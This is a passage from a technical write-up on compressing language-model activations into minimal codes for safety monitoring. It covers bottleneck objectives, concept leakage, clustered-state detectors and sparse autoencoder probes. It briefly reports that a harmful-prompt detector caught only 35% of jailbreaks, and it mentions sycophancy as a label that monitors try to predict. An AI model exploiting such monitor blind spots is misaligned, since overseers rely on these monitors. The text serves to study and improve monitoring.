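Squaring makes each additional nat add a larger penalty than the last, so different values of λ select different points even on a straight line. On MNIST, the standard objective gave only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed code, one cluster per digit, or a single cluster for everything. The squared version gave 10, 6, 3 and 1 clusters as λ rose from 0.05 to 2. But the groupings were arbitrary. One three-cluster solution put 1 and 7 in separate clusters of their own and the other eight digits together, and other runs with the same λ grouped the digits differently.

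If the activations fully determine a yes-or-no label, the label splits them into two cells, and the only coarser partition is a constant. Even the squared objective therefore can't produce a meaningful intermediate code. Graded labels make the trade-off informative again. In the eight-pattern example, every chance is strictly between 0 and 1, which guarantees that the trade-off curve bends. For real prompts, these chances can come from the share of annotators who call an answer unsafe or the fraction of sampled answers that are harmful. Piran and colleagues instead assume a noise model when the labels are deterministic, but the intermediate codes then depend on that assumption. If the assumed error rate is the same for every prompt, there are still only two distinct chances.

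### How much a single number stores

Another problem is that I(A;T) is typically infinite when T is a deterministic function of A with a continuous range of values, because a real number has infinitely many decimal places. By this measure, a logistic probe's score is no smaller than the full activation. Treating the recorded prompts as the whole distribution makes I(A;T) finite but no more useful, since any score that takes a different value on each of the n prompts gives ln n nats.

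Adding noise solves this, at the price of making the answer depend on the noise. Suppose a normally distributed score has a standard deviation of 1. With independent normal noise of standard deviation s, the noisy score stores

½ ln(1 + 1/s²)

nats about the original. That is 2.3 nats for s = 0.1 and 4.6 for s = 0.01. A claim that a code holds "2.3 nats" therefore means little without the noise model. In the variational method, the encoder learns the noise and the fixed distribution r sets the scale, so both belong in any report of the result.

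The same problem undermined a well-known claim that ordinary training compresses by itself. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks first fit the labels and then shed irrelevant information about the input. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy review later work that found no compression phase in networks with a different activation function. They also explain that I(A;T) can't change during training in the deterministic networks that the experiments used. The experiments estimated it by sorting activations into bins, and the estimates reflected inputs with the same label clustering together. The clustering is real, but it gives no reason to assume that a language model's later layers hold a minimal code for harmfulness.

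A code with k distinct values avoids the difficulty, because it stores at most ln k nats with no noise at all.

### Codes made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses an encoder to map the input to scores for a list of named concepts, then a classifier to predict the label from those scores (*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, 2025). The encoder learns each concept from annotated examples. For a safety label, the concepts could be the three features from the second section: asking for instructions, naming a victim and asking how to avoid detection.

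An auditor could then in principle read the code directly, but the scores are usually continuous and can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the vocabulary leaves out whether the request names a victim. The true values of the other two features provide 0.025 of the 0.035 nats of information available about the label. But if the score for "asks for instructions" is 0.02 higher whenever the request names a victim, the classifier can recover all 0.035 nats, even though every concept prediction is still correct when rounded to yes or no.

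This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted score and C the true concept. In the example the difference is 0.010 nats. The scores can also leak information about each other. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses accuracy instead, counting how far a model exceeds the best possible predictor with access to the true concepts. That measure is zero for any model below the limit, so it misses leakage in a model that is also bad at recognising its concepts.

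*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which trains each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. The paper's minimal concept bottleneck models add an information penalty to each part of the code so that it keeps only information relevant to its own concept. A cruder remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage is weaker with binary values but still occurs.

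*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four architectures on automatically discovered concepts. Leakage about the task was 0.052 for the standard design, 0.098 for one that represents each concept by a vector, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses the concepts. A low leakage score is therefore evidence of a clean code only if the model predicts from that code. The comparison used a single seed, so the ranking of the two leakiest designs is uncertain.

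Leakage may do no harm in monitoring, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing a bypass can make predictions much worse. But leakage invalidates a claim about which distinctions matter, because the code may be sufficient when the named concepts are not. To check for this, one can replace the scores with the annotated yes-or-no values, refit the classifier and measure how much the held-out log loss rises.

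*Safe Transformer* (2026) adds a bottleneck between the layers of a language model. The bottleneck produces one bit, the shortest possible code, trained to indicate whether the prompt is safe. It also produces other bits with no assigned meaning, which preserve the content needed to write an answer. The safety bit is easy to read and gives direct control over the model's behaviour. It may not be sufficient, though, because the other bits have to represent what the user asked for and very likely contain information about how harmful the request was.

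### Clustering activations into states

Clustering gives a discrete code without named concepts. Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, use it to detect harmful prompts and conversations. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect 256 safe and 64 harmful prompts, each also in a version with an answer, and record the activations at the model's middle layer.
2. Find the top eight principal components and reduce every activation to its eight coordinates along them.
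3. Group the results into 32 clusters with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Each cluster is an abstract state.
4. Give each state a safety score, the fraction of its training inputs that were safe. Then count how often safe text moves from one state to another as the model reads it token by token, which gives a Markov chain of transition probabilities.
5. For a new input, add up the safety scores of the last three states and the probabilities of the two transitions between them. A low total counts as unsafe.

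A conversation's score is the lower of the totals for the prompt and the whole exchange. The AUROC averaged 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations across six models of about 7 billion parameters. On prompts, five models reached at least 0.983, while Koala reached 0.890. State scores alone reached 0.920 on prompts and transitions alone reached 0.865, so both contributed. An earlier method that clustered general activations needed hundreds to millions of states.

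These numbers show that a coarse code can be a good detector, but they are weak evidence that the code is minimal or that 32 is the right number of states. The final score is computed from three consecutive states, which allows 32,768 combinations. In a sweep on one model, Vicuna, eight states in two dimensions scored 0.988, about the same as the default settings' 0.992. Five runs of K-means with the default settings on that model gave scores from 0.965 to 1.000, so most of the differences in the sweep could be due to chance. Wei and colleagues did not test fewer than eight states.

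Neither the components nor the clusters depend on the labels. K-means separates activations that are far apart even if they are equally risky, whereas a minimal code would merge them. A simple follow-up would be to merge states with similar safety scores and see whether held-out log loss rises. The scores would need smoothing first, because a state whose training inputs were all safe would otherwise give an unsafe input zero probability of being unsafe.

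The test was easy because the safe inputs came from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests such as naming the primary colours, and the harmful ones from AdvBench, whose prompts are openly malicious. The paper's sample harmful answer opens with a cheerful agreement to help, and if most harmful answers do, the conversation score may partly detect that phrase. At the threshold chosen for accuracy, the method caught 87% of harmful prompts from other datasets but only 35% of jailbreaks, and 14% of those from WildJailbreak. A code that is nearly sufficient for telling Alpaca from AdvBench lacks much of what separates a disguised harmful request from an ordinary one.

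### Macrostates

All the codes so far are built for a particular label or tested on one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, look for a coarse description of the model's computation as a whole, in the way that temperature and pressure describe a gas. An encoder compresses all the activations up to token t, at one middle layer, into a macrostate z_t of 128 numbers. A second network predicts the next macrostate from the current one, and the two are trained together. The aim is approximate closure:

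I(z_{t+1}; z_t, x_t) ≈ I(z_{t+1}; z_t)

where x_t is the full set of activations so far. This is approximate sufficiency with the code's own future in place of the safety label. The condition alone is too easy to meet, because a constant predicts itself perfectly. Training avoids that solution by predicting the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu studied GPT-OSS-20B solving mathematical problems. They clustered the macrostates into 64 states and merged these into 12 groups. The groups corresponded to recognisable phases such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking the result. A panel of language models rated how well a description based only on the sequence of groups matched a description based on the text. The average rating was 5.74 out of 10, compared with 3.52 for sparse autoencoder features.

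Their test on sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user who is wrong, is more relevant to safety labels. From the first 5–10% of an answer, the unsupervised macrostate predicted sycophancy better than chance but worse than one also trained with the sycophancy labels. A summary that captures the general course of a computation can therefore omit a distinction needed to predict a particular label.

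The supervised macrostate also beat every probe on the raw activations, including a trained transformer block with access to the same preceding tokens. Since processing the activations can't add information, the advantage must come from the macrostate being easier for a simple classifier to use, or from what the encoder learned from the extra training signal. All the macrostates had 128 numbers, and the comparison doesn't show how many of them are needed for the prediction.

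### Choosing a method and a size

For a single yes-or-no label, it is usually better to start with a probe. Only the chance of an unsafe output matters, so one can fit the best available classifier, calibrate its score and divide the score into bins. This gives an approximate bottleneck code without a new training objective, and the bins are ordered by risk, unlike clusters in eight dimensions.

A trained bottleneck makes more sense when the label has many values, or when one code has to serve several labels and the question is how finely to record each. It also helps when the code has to combine many tokens or layers, or when the claim is about how much information is stored, since a probe doesn't bound that. The code has to be trained on the labels and losses it will be used for, because retraining the decoder later can't recover what the encoder dropped, as Sevetlidis's frozen classification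 codes showed.

λ can be chosen by training the bottleneck over a wide range of values, say from 0.0001 to 1 in equal ratios, with several seeds for each. Fitting a fresh decoder to each frozen encoder's codes then avoids counting a badly trained decoder as lost information. On a plot of held-out log loss against the KL term, the code to keep is the one with the lowest KL term among those whose upper confidence limit on excess loss is within the tolerance.

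Training often produces a constant code, but this doesn't show that the activations are uninformative. In the eight-pattern example, the best code stores nothing when λ is above about 0.07. If the code collapses to a constant, the first thing to try is a λ ten or a hundred times smaller. If the results jump from a constant code to a full copy of the label with nothing in between, the label is probably close to deterministic, and a finer grid of λ values won't help.

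The number of cells can be chosen the same way, by adding cells until the excess loss is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.002 nats, the eight patterns in the table need four cells. Adding cells also raises the loss on new cases. By the large-sample rule, 32 cells estimated from 640 training inputs, as in *ReGA*, would add about 0.025 nats. This hardly matters in *ReGA*, where the labels are easy to separate, but for the eight patterns it would cancel most of the improvement the activations can provide.

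## Selecting the fewest sparse autoencoder features

A trained bottleneck can produce a very small code, but someone has to work out afterwards what each number in it represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead provides a dictionary of features that people or language models can describe. To find a coarse representation, we can then search for the smallest set of these features that still predicts the label.

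### How an SAE builds its dictionary

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then adds up the corresponding directions to approximate the activation:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are constants, and each column of D is a direction of length 1. The standard SAE minimises the average of

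‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how sparse the result is. If the directions could have any length, the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening D.

This penalty also makes the strengths too small, which researchers call shrinkage. If a single feature with true strength a explains an activation, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The TopK variant removes the penalty and limits the number of active features directly:

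z = TopK_s(ReLU(Wh + b))

TopK_s keeps the s largest values and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues recommend this variant when compute is limited, because it has no λ to tune. They report that s is usually between 32 and 150. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses s = 64 and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active on any token.

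Neither loss contains the safety label, so a distinction that matters for safety but explains little of the variation in the activations may have no feature of its own.

### From a dictionary to a short list

Selecting features starts like fitting a probe, except that we encode the recorded activations with the SAE and pool, or combine, each feature's strengths over the tokens of a prompt. How we pool them can matter more than which features we choose. Delisle and Tan used 20 features to classify sentiment, emotion and news topics, and averaging over the first 64 tokens gave an accuracy 8 to 18 points higher than using the last token, depending on the model. In Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that taking each feature's maximum over the prompt worked best for detecting harmful intent. Using the feature strengths at the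 marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well, probably because the model had already gathered the relevant information there.

The next step is to rank the features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, score each one by the difference between its mean strengths in the two classes:

score_i = | mean of z_i over unsafe prompts − mean of z_i over safe prompts |

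They then fit a logistic probe to the k features with the highest scores. To find the smallest adequate k, we can start at 1 and keep doubling until the upper confidence limit of the probe's excess log loss over the best probe on the full activations falls below the tolerance. We can then try values between the last two.

The score depends on the units of each feature. A feature that fires at strength 50 on an extra 1% of unsafe prompts scores 0.5, while one that fires at strength 1 on an extra 40% scores 0.4. Dividing each score by the feature's standard deviation corrects this. Chance is a larger problem because dictionaries contain so many features. With 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, the best of 131,072 independent, useless features would reach an AUROC of roughly 0.75 on those prompts. The ranking must therefore use only training cases, with separate cases for the final loss, as with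 restricted probes.

### Ranking features one at a time or together

Ranking features separately can miss two that matter only in combination. Suppose a test set contains requests for harmful help and requests for safety advice, and half of each begin with an instruction to do the opposite of what follows. The dictionary has one feature for harmful content and another for the instruction to do the opposite. All four combinations of these features are equally common, and the output is unsafe 90% of the time when exactly one feature is on and 10% of the time otherwise.

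Each of the two features is on in half of the safe cases and half of the unsafe ones, so both score zero. Together they lower the best log loss from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. A feature for profanity that is on in 55% of unsafe cases and 45% of safe ones would rank above both, although it lowers the loss only to 0.688.

The alternative is to fit all the features at once with a penalty that removes most of them. L1 fitting uses the penalty on absolute weights from the section on probes, λ Σ|w_i|. It can keep a feature that is useless alone but cancels noise in another, as in the two-coordinate example there. It doesn't help with the inverted requests, because the class means are equal and so no linear probe can beat a constant forecast. To find that pair of features, we need a reader that makes a separate forecast for each combination, and a search that tries the two features together.

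Such a search soon takes a lot of computation. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. Keeping only the 200 highest-ranked features reduces the triples to 1.3 million, but ranking features separately would already have excluded the inverted pair. Training a flexible classifier on all the features is a check that takes less computation. If it does no better than a logistic probe, there is less reason to search for combinations.

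Duplicates cause the opposite problem, in which the list is too long. In the three-feature version of the eight-pattern example, the mean difference is 0.25 for "asks for instructions" and 0.083 for each of the other two features. Suppose the dictionary contains five copies of the instructions feature. Separate ranking puts all five first, and the last four improve nothing:

| Features kept | Excess log loss (nats) |
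|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.0105 |
| Five copies of instructions | 0.0105 |
| Instructions, avoiding detection | 0.0100 |
| Instructions, victim | 0.0023 |
| Instructions, victim, avoiding detection | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.003 nats, two features are enough, but taking features in ranked order requires six or seven. The features for naming a victim and avoiding detection have equal scores when ranked separately, so the number depends on which one is ranked first. But once the instructions feature is in the set, adding the victim feature lowers the loss by 0.0082 nats, while adding the detection feature lowers it by only 0.0005.

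Stepwise selection never adds an exact copy of a selected feature, because each step adds the feature that most lowers the loss given those already chosen. L1 fitting usually removes copies too, but which one it keeps is arbitrary because the penalty is the same however the copies share their total weight. The elastic net adds a second penalty, λ₂ Σ w_i², which is lowest when copies share the weight equally, so it keeps all of them. This makes the selection less arbitrary but the list longer. L1 is therefore better than the elastic net for reaching the smallest k, and refitting without the penalty afterwards keeps the remaining weights from being too small.

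Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared ranking by mean difference with L1 fitting and a refit, and the two gave similar results for harmful intent. This suggests that redundancy wasn't a major problem in their data. It is little evidence about combinations like the inverted requests, which neither method can find. One can look for near-copies directly by comparing the decoder directions. Barez and colleagues note that duplicated features also tend to be active together.

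### Why the dictionary changes the answer

The smallest k depends on the dictionary and can differ greatly between two dictionaries for the same activations. One reason is splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. That helps someone who wants to tell the two apart, but predicting a broad label then takes more features. Suppose harmful requests fall evenly into ten topics, each with a feature that fires on every request about its topic and on nothing else. A set of k of these features then has an AUROC of 0.5 + k/20, so one feature gives 0.55 and a perfect score takes all ten. A dictionary with one general feature for harm would need only that feature for a perfect score.

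The average effect seems to be smaller than this example suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary width made relatively little difference to their probes, but allowing more active features per token improved them.

Absorption makes a general feature unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that stays off for "short", because a feature for that word already includes part of the starts-with-S direction. This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular unit directions, one for the initial letter and one for the word. Two separate features with strength 1 have a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions, with strength √2, reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. With TopK, the merged feature uses only one of the s allowed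 active features, leaving room for another.

Absorption could keep a feature for harmful requests from activating on, for example, requests about weapons, because a weapons feature activates instead. To predict harm, we would need the general feature and every specific one that has absorbed part of it. The gaps are hard to see from the general feature's description, since every text that activates it really is harmful. A linear probe for the same concept can reveal them. Inputs where the probe's score is high but the feature is inactive are suspicious, especially if another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe.

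Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often readable features fail in this way, whatever the cause. For each feature, a language model read 15 texts that activated it and wrote ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activated it. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had descriptions that an automatic measure rated very good. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges read 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature and found 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider, across seven variants. These figures may be too favourable, because the tests had to leave out 79% of the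 features in the million-feature dictionary, including those that fired too rarely to test.

The dictionary can also lack the relevant information altogether, and then no k is large enough. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes for harmful intent on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h. Performance fell by 0.002 on test data like the training data and by 0.048 on new kinds of prompt. A linear probe on ĥ is also a linear probe on the features, because w·Dz = (Dᵀw)·z. With ideal training, a linear probe on all the features would therefore do at least as well as one on ĥ, so these figures may overstate how much information the features lack.

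The usual measure of reconstruction quality can hide such losses. Delisle and Tan found that one direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. If this share is w₁, the unexplained fraction of variance (FVU) splits into

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest

An SAE that reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly will explain most of the total variance, however poorly it reconstructs the rest. In one study, SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The dominant direction was nearly useless for classification, with an average accuracy of 38% to 40% over tasks with two to six classes, so the missing third was in the part of the activations that was useful for classification. Many public SAEs avoid most of this problem by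 normalising the activations or leaving out extreme ones.

Even good reconstruction wouldn't show that the dictionary contains the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data where those features were known. A subset of SAE features can still predict a property well when the dictionary misses most true features, because a weighted sum of the wrong directions can approximate the right one. But the selected features are then weaker evidence of which distinctions the model makes.

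### How SAE features compare with plain probes

A plain linear probe already reduces the activation to one number, so if the features' names don't matter, a set of k features is no smaller. Supporters of SAEs had hoped that probes on SAE features would predict better when data are scarce or conditions change, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

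Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other methods improves performance on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score and evaluated it on test data. With plentiful, balanced data, they selected an SAE probe in 14 of the tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave no average advantage when the training set was reduced to as few as two examples or when one class was rare.

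Where validation data would have been misleading, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better when they flipped up to half of the training labels, and it often did worse on eight test sets with changed language, names or style. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" fit the texts that activated the feature, but wrongly implied that it would detect the phrase in French too.

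Some earlier results favoured SAEs partly because of the baselines used. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that took each feature's maximum over the prompt beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, with learned attention weights, the figure fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues raise the same concern about work by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes beat baselines on safety-relevant datasets. Those SAE probes used all the tokens and the whole dictionary, while the baselines used a single token.

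The study by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues is closest to the problem here because its label was harmful intent. They trained on 4,046 prompts based on Alpaca and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Four kinds of jailbreak made some harmful prompts harder to recognise. Other prompts were harmless but looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a harmful text. They tested on 3,850 new prompts with different sources, jailbreaks and disguises.

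The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original distribution and 0.999 on the new one. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together fit it well, but they did clearly worse than the plain probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The team gives several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions. Accidental patterns may also have their own features, in which case limiting the number of features wouldn't tend to exclude them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. This result and other negative ones led the team to deprioritize fundamental SAE research, though they still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also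 allows that future SAEs might succeed where current ones don't.

Delisle and Tan add a clearer picture of how performance grows with k. By default they trained five SAEs with different seeds for each model, ranked the features by their mutual information with the label, and averaged accuracy over four text classification tasks:

| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Full activation |
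|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

Twenty features chosen at random reached only about 46% to 48%, so the ranking finds relevant ones. Going from 20 to 100 features adds roughly three to four points, but the result with 100 is still 1.0 to 4.2 points below the full activation across all eight models. That is close enough for a tolerance of five points, but a tolerance of half a point would require more features, and perhaps no number would be enough. The single-feature column is a hard test because one task has four classes and another has six. The SAEs were small and trained only on Wikipedia text, so larger public ones might do better.

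Retraining the SAEs with the dominant direction removed from the activations made the most important features much more reproducible across seeds, but changed the average accuracy with 20 features by less than a point. SAE features that vary across seeds can therefore support predictions about as good as those from stable features.

Overall, these comparisons favour the plain probe when only prediction matters. They are less decisive about whether a small set of features can be good enough, because they measure AUROC or accuracy rather than excess log loss. An AUROC close to 1 on data as easy as HarmBench and Alpaca also makes differences hard to see. Li and Shen's audit of on/off features, described earlier, measured a loss directly and found a large gap with two features.

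### Finding a dictionary with detailed safety features

If the aim is a readable account of different kinds of harm, the dictionary itself needs choosing with safety in mind. Writing descriptions for every feature of every candidate SAE would be far too expensive. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, propose a test that needs no descriptions. They start with a query about a concept such as violence and have a language model write a partner that omits the concept but keeps the rest of the wording as close as possible. For n such pairs, each feature gets a frequency:

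freq = (number of pairs where it fires on the original but not on the partner) / n

They then count the features with a frequency above 0.25, and also average the frequency over the whole dictionary. They chose the threshold because it separated their SAEs well. Another argument for it is that a feature that fires at random on a fraction q of texts has an expected frequency of q(1 − q), which is never above 0.25.

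The test used 10,000 pairs about politics, pornography, violence and terror, and SAEs with 20,480 features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The results below are for SAEs trained on the output of one feed-forward network:

| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Features above 0.25 | Safety features after full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
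| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error had no identifiable safety features, while the one with 200 active features had the most. The quick count picked out this SAE as the best before anyone had generated descriptions. Its descriptions were somewhat poorer, though. Predictions based on them had an average correlation of 0.29 with the features' actual activity, against 0.37 for the SAE with 20 active features.

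Weng and colleagues also argue against using sparse probing to choose among SAEs. In their tests, its results depended heavily on k, and they object that it considers only the few most predictive features in the dictionary. That objection is fair if the goal is a catalogue of safety concepts, but finding the fewest features for one label depends on how good those few are. A detailed catalogue may even make this harder, because a broad label could need a large number of narrow features. The final database has 1,758 safety features from five layers, 309 of them about pornography, and many describe narrow categories such as the address patterns of adult websites.

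A large catalogue can still have gaps. In one test, the model identified OnlyFans as an adult site with high confidence, but the three features that tracked other adult sites barely responded. The evidence is also mostly correlational, and the database doesn't cover deception or privacy.

The pairs are useful for selecting features from any dictionary. The two texts in a pair share most of their wording, so differences in topic and format between the safe and unsafe sets affect the ranking less.

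### Using the names to find accidental cues

The most convincing use of readable features so far has been finding faults in datasets. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked at the features that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, one of the top ones responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed this and other format differences before the main comparison, so the plain probe also benefited from what they had found with the SAE. The safe prompts in *ReGA* also came from Alpaca, so a similar cue may have made that test easier.

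Kantamneni and colleagues found a comparable fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. A single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A one-feature representation would have looked impressively coarse but contained almost nothing about who wrote the text.

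They also found a case where a single feature was more reliable than the labels. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many sentences that activated a feature for bad grammar were labelled "grammatical", and most of these labels were wrong. The verdicts of a panel of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature matched the panel more often than a logistic probe on the activations did, probably because the probe had learned some of the labelling errors. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

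A plain probe can also reveal these problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. A plain probe also exposed the wrong grammar labels. The SAE still has practical advantages. Public tools already describe many features, and a list of features can separate independent cues that a probe combines into one score. The SAE can also come from a different model, because the cue is in the data. A team that monitors a large model without an SAE can encode its training prompts with a public SAE for a smaller model, read the descriptions of the top features, and correct the dataset before fitting a probe.

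## Why the coarsest representation stops being unique when sufficiency is approximate

If two teams each find the coarsest exactly sufficient representation of the same activations, they will find the same one. If they accept slightly worse predictions, they can end up with different sets of cells or SAE features that are the same size and predict almost equally well. This matters little for a monitor, but it is a problem for claims about which distinctions the model makes, because one team's representation may include a distinction that the other's lacks.

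### The exact case

Suppose T and T′ are both coarsest sufficient representations. By definition, each is a function of every sufficient representation, so each is a function of the other. They therefore sort activations into the same cells and can differ only in the cells' labels.

A coarsest sufficient representation exists whenever each input has a unique best prediction, because the Bayes quotient is then a function of every sufficient representation. Sevetlidis calls this uniqueness up to information equivalence, meaning that two minimal representations can use different coordinates but contain the same information about the input. Meng and colleagues prove the same for their codes of valid claims, where all codes with the fewest values have the same cells. We therefore have to compare two codes by their cells rather than by the numbers that label those cells.

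The argument fails when two actions tie. Number the five cells of the running example from 1 to 5 in order of their chance of an unsafe output (0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.42). Suppose a missed unsafe output costs 74 units and a false alarm 26. The alarm threshold is then exactly 0.26, and in cell 3 silence and an alarm both cost 19.24 on average. Cell 3 can join either side:

{1,2,3} {4,5} or {1,2} {3,4,5}

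Both groupings have the lowest possible loss, and neither determines the other. A representation that can be computed from either grouping alone must have one value for cells 1, 2 and 3 and one value for cells 3, 4 and 5. Cell 3 is in both sets, so the representation is constant. A constant isn't sufficient, because an alarm that always sounds or never sounds has a higher loss. No sufficient representation here is a function of every other sufficient one, so none meets the strict definition of "coarsest".

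Exact ties are unlikely when probabilities vary continuously, but they are common when losses come from a coarse scoring scale. In Li and Shen's study of a controller that assists, asks for clarification or refuses, two or more strategies tied for the best automatic score in 90 of 176 cases.

### Being close is not transitive

A tolerance creates the same freedom even without ties. Equality sorts inputs into cells because it is transitive, meaning that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. Closeness isn't transitive, so the cells are no longer determined. If chances within a cell may differ by at most 0.10, an input with chance 0.18 can share a cell with one at 0.10 or one at 0.26, but not both, because those two are 0.16 apart.

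If each cell can contain chances up to 0.10 apart, a cell holds at most two neighbouring values, so five values need at least three cells. Three groupings achieve this:

| Cells | Forecasts | Excess log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} {3,4} {5} | 0.14, 0.30, 0.42 | 0.0042 |
| {1,2} {3} {4,5} | 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.0041 |
| {1} {2,3} {4,5} | 0.10, 0.22, 0.38 | 0.0032 |

The last grouping has the lowest log loss, because a given difference in probability adds more loss near zero than near one half. Under Brier loss, all three have the same excess loss, 0.00128. Even under log loss, the best two groupings differ by only 0.0008 nats. A paired comparison needs about 80,000 held-out cases before that difference reaches two standard errors, so data would rarely show which is better.

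The first grouping puts cells 1 and 2 together and cells 3 and 4 together, while the last puts 2 and 3 together and 4 and 5 together, so again only a constant is a function of both groupings. An auditor using the first grouping would report that the model's internal state separates 0.18 from 0.26, but an auditor using the last would report that it doesn't.

A tolerance of 0.005 nats on average log loss allows exactly the same eight groupings of the five cells as the limit of 0.10: the original five cells, the four groupings that merge one neighbouring pair, and the three groupings in the table.

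Adding a sixth value can make the smallest grouping unique. If the sixth value has a chance of 0.50 and all six values are equally common, the only allowed grouping into three is {1,2} {3,4} {5,6}. This groups the first five values as in the first row of the table, which had the highest log loss. The sixth value therefore changes the preferred grouping of the first five, even though their chances stay the same.

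A search can also miss the unique answer. Greedy merging starts with each value in its own cell and joins two cells whenever the result stays within the limit. If it first joins 0.18 with 0.26 and then 0.34 with 0.42, it stops at

{1} {2,3} {4,5} {6}

because every further merge would exceed the limit. Always choosing the merge with the lowest cost in log loss happens to avoid this trap. It joins 0.42 with 0.50 first and ends with three cells. Under Brier loss, all five possible first merges cost the same, so the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. The four-cell grouping also shows that the unique three-cell answer isn't the coarsest in the strict sense. Both meet the tolerance, but someone who knows only that a pattern is in {2,3} can't tell whether it belongs in {1,2} or {3,4}.

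Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, faces the same difficulty when grouping summaries of an agent's history whose value estimates differ by at most ε, because some summaries are close to several groups. Majeed proposes going through the summaries in a fixed order, putting each one in the first group whose members are all within ε of it, and starting a new group if there is none. This always produces a partition, but the partition depends on the order. In the five-value example, going from the lowest chance to the highest gives {1,2} {3,4} {5}, and going from the highest to the lowest gives {1} {2,3} {4,5}.

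For a single yes-or-no label, this sweep does at least find the smallest number of cells, because the probabilities lie on a line and each cell can extend as far as the limit allows. Dynamic programming can find the grouping with the lowest average log loss for any given number of cells.

### When each merge affects the others

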